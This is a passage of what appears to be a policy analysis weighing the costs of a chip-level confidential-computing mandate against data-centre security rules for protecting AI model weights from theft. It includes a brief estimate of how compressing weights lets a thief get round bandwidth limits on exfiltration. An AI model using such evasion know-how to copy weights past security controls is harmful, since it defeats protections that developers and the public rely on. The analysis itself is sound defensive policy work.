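Using the same numbers, the cost of delay depends on how much a theft would cost. If a theft would cost $1 trillion, the mandate prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year for $2 billion, so each year of delay loses $3 billion. If a theft would cost $400 billion, delay costs nothing, and at $200 billion it saves $1 billion a year. The long lead time of silicon is therefore a reason to hurry only for those who already believe the mandate is worth having.

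### Other ways to spend the money

A rule covering the security of the whole data centre and the laboratory that uses it could address far more of the risk. RAND doesn't call for confidential computing until SL4. Up to SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, it recommends measures such as keeping the weights in a few guarded places, letting staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and requiring two or more people to approve sensitive actions. These measures would hinder a bribed employee or a thief with a stolen password, whom secure chips often wouldn't stop. If such a rule also cost $2 billion a year and stopped a quarter of all serious thefts, it would pay for itself once a theft cost more than $160 billion.

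A data centre can also limit how fast information leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days, long enough for somebody to notice. But a thief who first compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size would need only about a week. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others said they wouldn't work and would disrupt normal service.

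Data-centre security rules work only if inspectors can enter the building and the host government isn't behind the theft. When a laboratory uses a foreign data centre, both conditions may fail, and protection inside the chip is then the only kind that doesn't rely on the operator's honesty. A chip mandate is therefore most useful where data-centre rules can't be enforced.

Government purchasing could pay for the first tamper-resistant accelerators, which private customers aren't asking for. Once Nvidia had designed one for the government, selling it to others would cost much less. Voluntary adoption is cheaper still, and governments can encourage it. CSIS suggests giving foreign buyers easier access to American technology if they agree to verification. According to Bues, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets security duties for banks and other financial firms, has increased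 demand for confidential computing. That law regulates the users of sensitive data, not chipmakers. Neither approach would reach the laboratories a mandate is meant for, which are those that prefer to save the money.

A legislature could also require makers to build the features into every covered chip, but require only laboratories with the most dangerous models to switch them on. Building them in would cost $0.7 billion a year in the example. If those models used 5 per cent of the chips, the cost of lost performance would fall from $20 billion to $1 billion a year. The mandate would then cost $1.7 billion a year in total, and would pay for itself if a theft cost more than $340 billion, assuming that it still stopped as many serious thefts.

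The regulator would have to decide which models qualify, and RAND calls assessing such large-scale risks a nascent field. The requirement would also have to take effect during training, when confidential computing slows the work most, because a model can become worth stealing before its training ends.
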